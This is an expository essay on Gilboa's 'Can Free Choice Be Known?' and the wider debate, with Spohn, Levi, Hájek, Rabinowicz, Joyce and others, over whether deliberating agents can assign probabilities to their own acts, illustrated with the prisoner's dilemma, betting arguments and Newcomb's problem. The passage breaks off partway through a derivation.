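# Gilboa's "Can Free Choice Be Known?" and whether agents can assign probabilities to their own acts

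## What did Gilboa argue?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard theory uses credences and utilities. Credences are the agent's degrees of belief in propositions, measured from 0 to 1, and they obey the laws of probability. Utilities measure how much the agent wants each outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow. A rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

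Agents have credences about things like tomorrow's rain or an opponent's next move, but philosophers and economists disagree over whether they can also have credences about the choice they are currently making. An act probability is a deliberating agent's credence that it will choose a particular option. The crowding-out thesis holds that an agent deliberating about a choice should not, or cannot, predict that choice. The weak version rules out certainty about the choice, and the strong version rules out any act probability. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi and Wolfgang Spohn each defended the thesis with their own arguments.

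The economist Itzhak Gilboa came to a related view through a puzzle about cooperation in game theory. In *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1993), he argued that people who build formal models of choice should define "decision", "choice" and "rationality" without assuming that the agent knows what it will choose. The paper first circulated at Northwestern University and became a chapter of *The Logic of Strategy* in 1999.

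### Identical players in a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each decide, without knowing what the other does, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the usual story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells. Cooperating means staying silent, and defecting means confessing and giving evidence against the partner. Call the players Ann and Bea. Their utilities, Ann's first, are these:

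| | Bea cooperates | Bea defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. If Bea cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bea defects, Ann gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Suppose Ann's credence that Bea cooperates is *p*, whatever Ann herself does. Then cooperating has expected utility 2*p*, and defecting has 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is 1 more for any value of *p*. The same reasoning applies to Bea, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the outcome where they both cooperate and get 2 each.

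Now suppose that Ann and Bea are equally rational and have the same information and preferences. Each will accept any reasoning the other accepts, so they must make the same choice. Game theorists call this the identicality assumption. It rules out the two of the table's four cells in which the players choose differently. The remaining outcomes are joint cooperation, worth 2 to Ann, and joint defection, worth 1. She should therefore cooperate, and so should Bea.

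Gilboa's abstract describes this argument as "borrowed from causal decision theory", which will puzzle present-day readers. Causal decision theory now means the view that an agent should value an act by the outcomes it would bring about, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Ann in her cell cannot influence Bea, so on that view she should defect. The argument for cooperating relies on Ann's act being a sign of Bea's, which is reasoning from the rival view, evidential decision theory. On that view, an agent should value an act by the outcomes to expect given that she performs it. Gilboa probably used the term in an older sense, for the whole literature in which the two views were debated, since he also refers in the abstract to "the classical problems of causal decision theory".

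The argument has never been generally accepted. The economist Giacomo Bonanno describes the usual objection in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Even if Ann is certain that her choice and Bea's will match, no law of nature or feature of the game stops her from defecting while Bea cooperates. That outcome is still causally possible, and the critics hold that a rational chooser must consider every causally possible outcome. Bonanno does not find this objection decisive. Game theorists readily allow a third player to think that two others will probably act alike, for instance because both went to the same business school, without supposing that either influences the other. Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief that Bea will match her might be far-fetched but need not be irrational.

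Gilboa argued that, "regardless of how one views this type of reasoning", the example exposes a possible inconsistency in how theorists formalise knowledge and choice.

### Players who know what they will do

The formalism is the epistemic model of a game. A payoff table lists what players can do and what they want, but not what they believe. To add beliefs, a theorist defines a set of possible states, each specifying what every player does, and then indicates which states each player considers possible.

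Gilboa cites the version in Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Each player in Aumann's model has a partition, which divides the states into non-overlapping cells. At any state, the player knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Aumann then makes "the modest assumption" that players know their own actions, which means that a player does the same thing at every state within a cell. A player is rational at a state if no other action would have had a higher expected payoff given the player's information. Aumann calculates what another action would have yielded by changing that player's action and keeping everyone else's the same. He proved that if all players are rational at every state, their play forms a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which each player acts on a private signal and none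 could gain by departing from it.

Aumann acknowledged that including a person's free choice in the description of the world seems odd. He answered that the model describes the situation from an outside observer's standpoint. Bea does not know what Ann will do, so a model of Bea's uncertainty has to include Ann's possible actions, and doing so does not limit Ann's freedom. He added that Ann learns about Bea from the information that led to her choice, not from the choice itself.

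### A model with two states

The difficulty arises from combining Aumann's assumption with identical players. The following reconstruction uses Aumann's format and is based on Gilboa's abstract. Because the players are assumed to be identical, there are only two states. Both cooperate in state α, and both defect in state β. Ann knows her own choice, so she can tell the two states apart, and at α she considers only α possible.

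To judge whether it is rational for her to cooperate at α, we have to compare the 2 she gets with what she would get by defecting. But she considers no state possible in which she defects, so her beliefs include no payoff from defecting to compare it with. Using probabilities does not help. By the standard formula, her credence that Bea cooperates given that she herself defects is her credence in both together divided by her credence that she defects, which is zero over zero and therefore undefined.

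Under Aumann's test, cooperating at α is irrational for Ann, because she would get 3 if she defected while Bea still cooperated. Defecting at β is rational, because she would lose the 1 she has if she alone switched to cooperation. But the payoff of 3 requires Ann to defect while Bea cooperates, and no state of the model contains that outcome. Aumann himself notes that whatever holds at every state is common knowledge among the players, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ann would therefore be judging her choice irrational by comparing it with an outcome that both players know will not happen.

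One could instead stipulate that if Ann were to defect, the true state would be β and Bea would defect too. Bonanno writes out a model with these two states and this stipulation, in which Ann is content to cooperate. But the stipulation is an addition, because nothing in the original two states favours moving to β over moving to a state outside the model.

To address this problem, Gilboa drops the assumption that Ann knows her own choice. She then considers both α and β possible. If she cooperates, the state is α and she gets 2; if she defects, the state is β and she gets 1. She can compare these outcomes within the model before deciding what to do, as people normally do.

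The remedy is compatible with defection. A theorist who rejects the identicality argument can include all four outcomes in the model, leave Ann's choice open, and give her the same expectation about what Bea will do whichever act she considers. Ann then compares 2*p* with 1 + 2*p*, as before, and defects.

The abstract describes only a "possible inconsistency", which is about the right strength, because Aumann could reply that states list what might in fact happen, the payoff table lists what players are able to do, and a test of rationality may draw on both. That seems a fair defence in ordinary games, where one player's choice is no guide to another's. But Aumann's definition tacitly assumes that a player who considers a different act should keep the same beliefs about everyone else. According to Bonanno, Oliver Board proved in 2006 that a test which spells out what players believe would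 happen if they acted differently agrees with Aumann's exactly when the players believe their choices are independent in this sense. When the players are identical, that assumption is what is in dispute, so a theorist has to state it explicitly.

### Knowledge, probability and models

The two-state example is an argument against agents knowing their own acts, and it gives much less support to a ban on assigning those acts probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent confident that she will cooperate. State β then has a credence of 0.1, every conditional probability has a value, and the comparison is still 2 against 1. The result would be the same if her confidence were 50 per cent or 1 per cent. The comparison breaks down only at 0 or 100 per cent. On its own, the example therefore supports the weak version of the crowding-out thesis.

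Gilboa's preference went further. In a passage of the chapter that Bonanno quotes, he is "generally happier" with models in which people have no beliefs, "let alone knowledge", about the choice they are currently making. To make that preference a requirement, one needs a reason to forbid probabilities that have no use in the decision, and such reasons have to come from Spohn and Levi.

Gilboa's recommendation is about how to formalise choice, although the abstract ends by mentioning determinism and free will, a subject Gilboa returned to in *Free Will* (2008). A modeller can leave Ann's opinion of her own choice out of the formalism without claiming that she has no such opinion. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek notes that Gilboa and Spohn state their views in terms of modelling, but he takes both to accept the stronger claim that a rational agent has no credences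 about her own choice while deliberating. Gilboa's published wording permits that reading but does not require it.

### The present choice only

Gilboa grants that people know a great deal about what they will do. In his example, you surely believe, and perhaps even know, that you will decide against jumping out of the window. He raises this as an objection to his own argument and answers that the exemption from belief applies only at the time of choice, within what he calls an "atom of decision". You may be as sure as you like about tomorrow's choice. The model treats the person who makes that choice as a different "agent" of the same decision maker, and today's agent may predict tomorrow's just as it may predict a stranger.

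We could not describe planning without allowing agents to have beliefs about their later acts. What a player should do now often depends on what she would do if she had to move again later, so she needs beliefs about that later move. Bonanno explains the difference between present and later acts in terms of control. The player fully controls her present act. She can form an intention about the later act or forecast it, but she cannot yet irrevocably settle it. Levi and Spohn also distinguish between present and later acts in this way.

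Gilboa took a similar approach in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997). The driver in that puzzle faces two exits and, at either one, cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had shown that such a driver may want to abandon a good plan on reaching an exit, even though the driver's preferences have not changed and the driver has learned nothing else. Gilboa thought the modeller had caused the problem by putting two decisions on one path into a single information set (a set of points the decision maker cannot distinguish). He wanted to split them, giving each decision its own agent, who takes the other agent's behaviour as given.

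How long an atom lasts is a harder question. Hájek describes a candidate who spends weeks choosing between jobs at two universities. Midway through, one dean raises the salary on offer by $10,000, and it seems natural for the candidate to become more confident of accepting that offer while still deliberating. If the atom covers all those weeks, Gilboa's rule forbids this sensible judgement. If it covers only the moment of signing, the rule permits the judgement as a forecast about a later agent, but then the rule has little to do with deliberation as most people know it. The shorter reading fits Gilboa's purposes better, since a modeller can place a decision at a single point in time. It also makes his thesis much more modest than Levi's slogan.

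### Beliefs held before the choice

Bonanno has built several models based on this proposal. Bonanno (2013), in *A dynamic epistemic characterization of backward induction without counterfactuals*, describes a game as it unfolds in time. A possible world is a pair made up of a state, which fixes the entire course of play, and an instant. In each world, the player whose turn it is has beliefs about what will happen if they take each available action. The player is rational if the action they take is the best one according to those beliefs.

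Bonanno separates Ann's beliefs from her act, so that one can judge the act by the beliefs. In the two-state example, Ann believes at both α and β that she will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. She is therefore rational at α, where she cooperates, and irrational at β, where she defects. Aumann's assumption that Ann knows what she does rules this out, because her beliefs would then have to differ between any two states in which she acts differently.

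The arrangement also changes the kind of conditional involved. Before Ann decides, she asks only what will happen if she defects. Once she has decided to cooperate, she has to ask what would have happened had she defected, and she needs a theory of which unrealised situation to consider. Bonanno gives the example of an office worker who wants to avoid the traffic. Before four o'clock she can ask what will happen if she leaves at four, but once she has stayed on, she can only ask what would have happened if she had left. Using beliefs held before deciding, Bonanno characterised backward induction, the method of solving a game by working back from its last move to its first, without formal machinery for counterfactuals. In *Rational play in games*, he extends the approach to games in which players may not know all the earlier moves, specifying beliefs only at the points that play actually reaches.

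So game theory does not need players who know their own present choices, at least for these purposes. But Bonanno's models do not prove that it must exclude such players. Ann still has a kind of attitude towards her own acts, since she treats each of them as open, and the models would still work if someone assigned a probability of 0.9 to one of those acts and then ignored it.

### Hájek's objections to the gap

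Hájek argues against the strong version of the thesis, understood as a claim about rational agents. Suppose that in the morning you think it as likely as not that you will order red wine at dinner, which defenders of the thesis allow. On this thesis, when you start to deliberate at seven o'clock, your credence of ½ has to disappear. When you decide on red, a credence appears again, now close to 1. But under conditionalization, the orthodox rule for changing credences, your new credence in a proposition should equal your old credence in it given the evidence you have just learned. Starting to deliberate doesn't give you evidence that would remove your credence, and once the credence is missing, the rule can't restore it because there is no old credence to update.

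A related principle, which Bas van Fraassen named Reflection, requires your present credence in a proposition to equal the average of the credences you might have in it at any given later time, weighted by how likely you think each one is. In the morning your credence about the wine is ½, but you know that at seven you will have no credence about it. The average is therefore undefined, and your present credence cannot equal it.

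Anyone who, like Gilboa, talks only about models can answer both points briefly. A model of the moment of choice leaves out certain opinions, but this doesn't imply that the person loses them while choosing and regains them afterwards. Someone who defends the thesis about minds needs a further argument. They could reply that conditionalization and Reflection govern opinions about matters the agent is finding out, and that deciding is not a way of finding out. They could also keep a restricted form of Reflection. Suppose that in the morning you have credence ½ that you will end up certain of red, and credence ½ that you will end up certain of white. Your expected credence in red after the choice is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, as Reflection requires. The principle fails only for the interval in which you have no credence to average. Hájek would say, with some justification, that this restriction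 exists only to protect the thesis, but it is a small restriction.

The weak version still faces part of the problem. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Someone who was certain yesterday that they would not jump out of the window today, and who must now treat jumping as open in order to choose, has made a change that the rule does not allow. Saying that yesterday's confidence fell slightly short of certainty would avoid this, but it is in tension with Gilboa's concession that one may even know such things.

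Hájek's twin case is a harder problem for the strong thesis. Suppose your twin faces the same decision as you, and you believe he will choose as you do. A credence of 0.8 that he will cooperate would then give you a credence of 0.8 that you will. Under the strong thesis, you can't have a credence about your own act, so you can't have one about his either, although his act is not under your control and you may have excellent evidence about it. The same problem can arise for your own future acts. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight, believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. He then can't have a credence about next Tuesday's choice either, although restricting the thesis to the present choice was supposed to allow one.

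This result already appears in the two-state model. Ann and Bea always make the same choice there, so when Gilboa's remedy removed Ann's knowledge of her own choice, it also removed her knowledge of Bea's. A defender of the remedy can accept this and reply that Ann still believes Bea will cooperate if Ann cooperates and defect if Ann defects. Those conditional beliefs are all Ann needs to compare the payoffs of 2 and 1, and Spohn later built a theory of equilibrium on dependencies of this kind. Hájek cannot easily object to conditional credences that are not derived from unconditional ones, since he has long argued that conditional probability is more basic.

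Suppose Ann reads that four in five people with Bea's upbringing cooperate. A bystander can adopt 0.8 as a credence about Bea, but Ann cannot do so until she has decided how to act. In the prisoner's dilemma she doesn't need that credence, even if she reasons causally, because defecting comes out ahead by 1 at every value of *p*. But in a game where the better act depends on *p*, a causal reasoner without a credence about Bea has no expected utilities to compare.

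## Why did Spohn and Levi reject probabilities for one's own acts?

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) compared several formal theories of decision. He judged them partly by the principle that an adequate quantitative model of decision contains no subjective probabilities for acts, either explicitly or implicitly. He thought almost everyone already followed this principle. He exempted only trivial conditional probabilities, such as a probability of 1 for an act given that same act.

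For Spohn, an act is anything completely under the agent's control in the model. Walking to the station is an act in a model that leaves out possible obstacles. If the model represents the walk step by step, the agent can be unsure of arriving, and the walk no longer counts as a single act.

People do say how likely they are to do things. Spohn gives the example of saying that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to be a prediction about circumstances, namely that the weather will probably not be warm enough and that nobody will offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argues that the principle is best read as covering acts the agent can perform now. Gilboa restricts his claim in the same way.

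Spohn saw that the principle also rules out overall credences about anything that depends on the act. Suppose your credence that you will catch a train is 0.9 if you take a taxi and 0.4 if you walk. If you also have an overall credence of 0.65 that you will catch it, your credence that you will take the taxi must be (0.65 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5. So if you have no credence about taking the taxi, you can't have an overall credence about catching the train either. Hájek's objection about the twin relies on the same arithmetic, and Spohn had accepted the result almost forty years earlier.

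### Levi's two theses

Levi credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him towards a similar view, which he defended in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz examined and rejected Spohn's and Levi's arguments. He took the weak thesis to be that a person making a choice gives no option a probability of 0 or 1.

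In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) replied that this weak thesis is still too strong. One objection, which he admits is a quibble, is that someone choosing between red and white wine can be certain of choosing one or the other, so at least one prediction about the choice has probability 1. The other is that Rabinowicz overlooks the difference between probability 1 and certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but we can't rule out a sequence in which it doesn't. So something can have probability 0 and still be what Levi calls a serious possibility, meaning it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes.

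Levi's weak thesis is that a deliberating agent should regard every option as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is that the agent should assign no probability to any hypothesis about which option they will choose, except 1 to choosing one of them and 0 to choosing none.

Like Levi, Gilboa objects to what Aumann assumed about players' own actions. Levi objects that Aumann gives all players the same prior probabilities for everyone's actions, so each player starts with probabilities for their own. But Gilboa claims less than Levi or Spohn. Spohn requires every adequate model to leave out act probabilities, while Gilboa only prefers models that do so. Levi goes beyond models and makes a claim about what a rational person should judge while deliberating.

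### Bets on one's own acts

Philosophers often measure credences by betting rates. Your betting rate on a proposition is the highest price you would pay for a bet on it, divided by the amount the bet pays if you win. If you would pay at most 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, your betting rate on rain is 0.7, and so is your credence by this method. Spohn argued that the method fails for your own acts, because you can decide whether the bet wins.

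Suppose option *a* is worth 5 to you and option *b* is worth 3, so you would normally do *a*. Someone offers you a bet that pays 10 if you do *b*. If you buy it at price *C* and do *b*, you end up with 3 + 10 − *C*, which is more than 5 whenever *C* is below 8. Your betting rate on *b* is therefore 8/10, or 0.8. If the bet pays only 4, the price limit is 2 and your rate is 0.5. For a bet that pays *S*, the limit is *S* − 2, so your rate approaches 1 as *S* grows. Your rate on *a* is 1 whatever the bet pays, because you can pay 10 for a bet that pays 10 if you do *a*, then do *a* and get your 10 back.

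These rates depend on the stake and on how much better *a* is than *b*, so they don't measure what you expect to do. They also couldn't be consistent credences, since you can do only one of the two acts, and 1 for *a* and 0.8 for *b* add up to 1.8.

Rabinowicz noticed that Spohn's reasoning assumes you are sure you will do *b* after buying the bet on it. Suppose you buy the bet for 7. You then end up with 6 if you do *b*, but −2 if you do *a*. Refusing the bet and doing *a* would have given you 5. If you decide about the bet separately, it is therefore worth buying only if you are more than 87.5 per cent confident that you will then do *b*. Being sure that you will do *b* means being sure that you will act rationally, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty for anyone who can work out which act is rational.

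Rabinowicz then repaired the argument. Offering you a bet on *b* makes *b* more attractive and raises whatever credence you had in *b*, so the bet can't measure the credence you had before the offer. He accepted that people have no betting rates for the options they are deliberating about, but concluded that credences don't always correspond to betting rates.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. In his view the betting cases show that act probabilities are hard to measure, which is no reason to call them incoherent. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake and his confidence would fall sharply. It would be odd to conclude that he had no credence about falling asleep before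 anyone mentioned the money. Hájek also points out that Levi, in another dispute, refused to equate credences with betting rates.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that could in principle measure an act probability. You agree to trade a bet on *b* at a fixed price without knowing whether you will have to buy or sell it. If you have no idea which, the agreement gives you no extra reason to do *b* or to avoid it. If you also judge agreements by their worst expected result, you will accept only when the price divided by the stake equals your credence in *b*. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare and that you would refuse under other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's. So the bet has little practical use, but it describes a betting disposition that would match a credence about one's own act.

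The betting argument still works for anyone who defines credences by choices among bets, as Frank Ramsey did in 1926. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare Ramsey's agent to someone setting a row of switches, where each switch accepts or declines a gamble and the pattern reveals the agent's credences. A gamble on the position of one switch just attaches a prize to that position. The agent's response shows which prize they prefer, not what they expect to do. Ramsey's theory therefore does not include act probabilities, though Liu and Price add that it can easily be extended to include them.

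### Rules that never exclude anything

Levi also uses betting rates, but for a different purpose. He calls an option available if the agent can choose it, and admissible if the principles of rational choice permit it. He wants to show that an agent who assigned probabilities to their own acts would find every available option admissible, so the principles would never rule any out.

Suppose again that *a* is worth 5 and *b* is worth 3, and that you have credences about which you will do, which equal your betting rates. Someone offers you a bet that pays 10 if you do *a*, at a price of 10. Doing *a* is worth 5 with or without the bet, while doing *b* is worth 3 without it and −7 with it. You can therefore pay the full 10 and lose nothing by doing *a*, so your betting rate on *a* is 1. Levi stresses that the price is exactly 10, not infinitesimally less, so he reads the rate as absolute certainty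 that you will do *a*. Doing *b* is then no longer a serious possibility. By the weak thesis, it is therefore not an available option, which leaves only *a*.

The same reasoning covers larger sets of options. If *a* and *b* are equally good and *c* is worse, you would pay the full stake for a bet that you will do either *a* or *b*, and *c* no longer counts as an available option. Levi gives up act probabilities because he thinks that principles of choice must sometimes divide the available options into those we may choose and those we may not.

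Rabinowicz replied that being willing to do *a* and take the bet does not make you willing to take the bet "on its own". His example is a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate but would not accelerate if there were any doubt about swerving. Similarly, you should not pay 10 to win 10 if there is some chance that you will do *b*.

Levi answered that this doubt cannot arise. If you are choosing among the four combinations, then doing *a* with the bet is one of your options, and an option is by definition something you are sure you will carry out if you choose it. If you consider the bet separately, because whether you do *a* is not up to you at that point, then you are not deliberating about *a*, and Levi allows you to have a credence about whether you will do it.

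This deals with the driver, but makes it harder to see why a betting rate of 1 should amount to certainty. You can pay 10 for the bet because you control whether you do *a*, even if you haven't made up your mind. If betting rates were credences, your rate of 1 on *a* would also require a rate of 0 on *b*, but in the earlier example you would pay up to 8 for a bet that pays 10 if you do *b*. Levi says his argument was always conditional on equating credences with betting rates. Someone who follows Rabinowicz or Joyce in rejecting that equation can therefore keep both act probabilities and principles that exclude some options.

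Hájek attacks other steps. A diner choosing between two equally good wines has a real choice even though both options are admissible, and might settle it by tossing a coin, with a credence of ½ in each. Hájek adds that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, but this reply is weaker than it looks because Levi derives that certainty from the betting rates rather than assuming it. Hájek's better point is that someone can be sure of choosing rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. People deliberate to find that out, and until they do, the worse options remain serious possibilities. Levi could restrict his thesis to ideal agents who see the answer at once, but such agents would have nothing to deliberate about.

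Levi concedes that an agent may consistently assign probabilities to their own acts, provided that the agent either accepts principles of choice that never exclude any option or stops using those probabilities to calculate expected utilities. In the second case, he calls the probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect on the decision. He rejects Rabinowicz's description of him and Spohn as arguing that agents cannot have betting rates for their own options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence".

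### Probabilities that do no work

After that concession, much depends on whether act probabilities are useless. Spohn argues that they are. An agent chooses the act they like best, and how much they like it depends on what they expect to come of it and how much they want those results. The probability of the act doesn't enter into this, and nobody could work it out from the agent's choices or preferences. Spohn thinks a model of decision should represent the attitudes that choices and preferences reveal, so he leaves act probabilities out. Levi agrees, because he thinks probability judgements are for calculating expected values.

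This is a good reason for a modeller to omit them, and it supports Gilboa's preference better than the two-state example does, but it is a poor reason to deny that people have them. Hájek quotes the philosopher Edward Elliott's comparison with preferences about the weather. In the standard theory, a preference for rain over sunshine makes no difference to your decision if you can't affect the weather, but you may still have that preference. Hájek thinks credences mainly record how uncertain we are, and only some of them help us to choose.

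Rabinowicz asks why anyone should discard a credence that does no harm, and suggests that act probabilities can save effort. A diner who is almost sure not to order the fish needn't spend long thinking about it. Rabinowicz reports Spohn's reply that decision theory does not describe the process of deliberating. Hájek also points to game theory, where a trembling-hand equilibrium gives every player a tiny probability of picking an action by mistake. That example is weaker support for his view, because players don't choose their mistakes.

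Joyce gives act probabilities a more important role. He agrees that they never justify an act, and that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. Like Levi, he even calls them a kind of epiphenomenon. But he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation causes behaviour. To see an act as under your control, you must believe that deciding on it will bring it about, and Joyce thinks you cannot decide deliberately without beliefs about what you are deciding. As you weigh the options, your confidence that you will decide on one of them rises or falls with how good it looks, and you have decided when you become certain. According to Joyce, this is not wishful thinking, because the beliefs make themselves true and so each rise in confidence supplies its own evidence.

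Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes a case in which an agent's probabilities for her own acts affect how good an act looks. You are aiming a gun at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Three people in ten have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, against 10 per cent of those without it. At first your credence that you have the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If you became certain that you would shoot, your credence in the lesion would rise to 0.75, and shooting would be worth −5. So the probability that you will shoot is evidence about what shooting would cause. Spohn's claim that an agent can ignore such probabilities seems right for most decisions, but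 in this one they affect the values the agent is comparing.

### Looking through one's own mind

If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. The philosopher Richard Moran, following Roy Edgley, calls this transparency. You answer whether you now believe something by considering whether it is true. To find out what you believed yesterday, or what somebody else believes, you need evidence about the believer. Moran extends the idea to action, saying that you normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by working out what to do.

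Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think this is what is right about the crowding-out thesis. (Their title plays on Hájek's name for it, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order toast this morning. While he is making up his mind, the second question just repeats the first. He can learn what he will do by deciding, but he can't at the same time predict his decision from his past breakfasts. This would answer Hájek's complaint that an agent should know more about their own choice than an onlooker does. The agent can know the choice by making it, which the onlooker can't do, but has to set aside the onlooker's method of prediction while deciding.

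Liu and Price accept that a phone in the guest's pocket could calculate a probability that he will order toast, and that he might remember an estimate he made the day before. They think whether to call these his credences is largely a matter of terminology. They say the same about whether a growing intention counts as a growing belief, as Joyce holds and Levi denies. But Joyce also holds that free agents may, while deliberating, ignore earlier evidence about what they are likely to do, and Liu and Price think this is the thesis worth defending.

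Their account of Joyce is convincing, because he and Levi agree about which reasons should guide a choice. It fits Hájek less well, because his part of the dispute is not just about words. Suppose that while Ann is still deliberating, someone offers her a bet on what Bea will do. Hájek would let Ann rely on what she has read about people like Bea, but the strong thesis would not, and this difference affects what she should pay for the bet.

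### Resolutions that may fail

Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that Hájek refuted a weak form of the thesis and missed the best one. She thinks choosing a wine is too easy to reveal the problem. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of past resolutions to exercise. Believing that they will finish the training goes against the evidence, but it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to do it while expecting to give up.

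Vavova compares this runner with a reliable athlete who has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the runner would be wrong to regard the training as the athlete regards the lottery, because whether to keep training is up to the runner. Hájek had objected that onlookers predict our choices without denying that we are free agents. Vavova replies that the bookmaker does disregard the runner's agency, but that this is harmless because the bookmaker isn't deciding what the runner should do.

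She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction. The runner should still take the 30 per cent seriously, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit should arrange some support. She tentatively suggests that the runner could have a lower credence in failing than the statistics indicate, or could treat the statistics as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

Vavova's examples show that the same probability can matter differently to an agent and to an observer. But the runner's doubts are about months of later choices, which Gilboa and Levi both allow an agent to predict. By Levi's definition, running the marathon isn't one of the runner's present options, because choosing it today doesn't guarantee that it will happen. Signing up today is an option, and Vavova's argument gives no reason to deny that the runner can have a credence about signing up.

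## Do evidential and causal decision theory need these probabilities?

Spohn and Levi both hold that act probabilities play no role in a decision. We can test this claim with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick brought to wide attention in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that you would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor guesses correctly for 99 per cent of the people who take one box and 99 per cent of those who take both.

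Evidential decision theory values an act *A* by this formula:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) × u(*A*, *K*)

Here *K* is a possible state of the world, u(*A*, *K*) is the utility of doing *A* in that state, and P(*K* | *A*) is your credence in the state given that you do *A*. The sign Σ means you add up the results for all the states. If utility equals dollars, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so you should take one box.

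Causal decision theory replaces the conditional credence with an unconditional one:

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × u(*A*, *K*)

In Joyce's version, each *K* is a full account of how the things you care about depend on what you do. In Newcomb's problem, the *K*s differ only in whether the million is in the opaque box. If your credence that it is there is *q*, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever the predictor guessed.

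Neither formula contains P(*A*), the probability of the act. If an agent needs act probabilities, it is only to obtain P(*K* | *A*) or P(*K*).

### Jeffrey's theory

The best-known version of evidential decision theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Leonard Savage's earlier theory assigned probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, and calculated the value of acts from these. Jeffrey assigned both a probability and a utility to every proposition, so "I take one box" has a probability, as "it will rain" does. Levi thinks Jeffrey misread Savage as treating acts, states and consequences as three different kinds of thing. On Levi's reading, Savage's distinction only restricts which propositions get probabilities in a given problem, and an act in one problem can be a state in another.

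Jeffrey derives an agent's probabilities from her preference ranking of all propositions. One such proposition is "I take either one box or both". Its value is the average of the values of the two acts, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's credence that she will take one box is 0.3, the proposition is worth 0.3 × 990,000 + 0.7 × 11,000 = 304,700. An agent who can put an exact value on this proposition therefore has an act probability. But she can compare taking one box, worth 990,000, with taking both, worth 11,000, without that value.

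A second difficulty, which Rabinowicz traces to Spohn, is like the one in the two-state model. The usual ratio definition gives P(*K* | *A*) no value if you assign *A* a credence of 0 or no credence at all. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore state Jeffrey's formula only for propositions with a credence above 0.

The alternative is to treat credences conditional on acts as basic. Frank Ramsey said in 1929, in a passage that Liu and Price quote, that we can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives the agent a separate probability function for each possible act. The agent then has one set of credences for the case where they take one box and another for the case where they take both, but no probability for either case.

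Rabinowicz proposes testing whether credences with such gaps are consistent by checking whether the gaps can be filled without breaking the laws of probability. The credences in Newcomb's problem pass, because 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with any act probability between 0 and 1. Levi agrees that rules of this kind are consistent with his thesis, and that they give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory does. The crowding-out thesis therefore rules out Jeffrey's complete ranking of propositions, but an evidential reasoner can still calculate expected utilities of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, and take one box. According to Rabinowicz, Jeffrey later accepted that an agent may have no probability for some propositions.

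### Act probabilities that follow from other credences

It is hard to keep such a gap open, because other credences can fill it. In Newcomb's problem, the laws of probability require that

P(million) = 0.99 × P(one box) + 0.01 × (1 − P(one box)) = 0.01 + 0.98 × P(one box).

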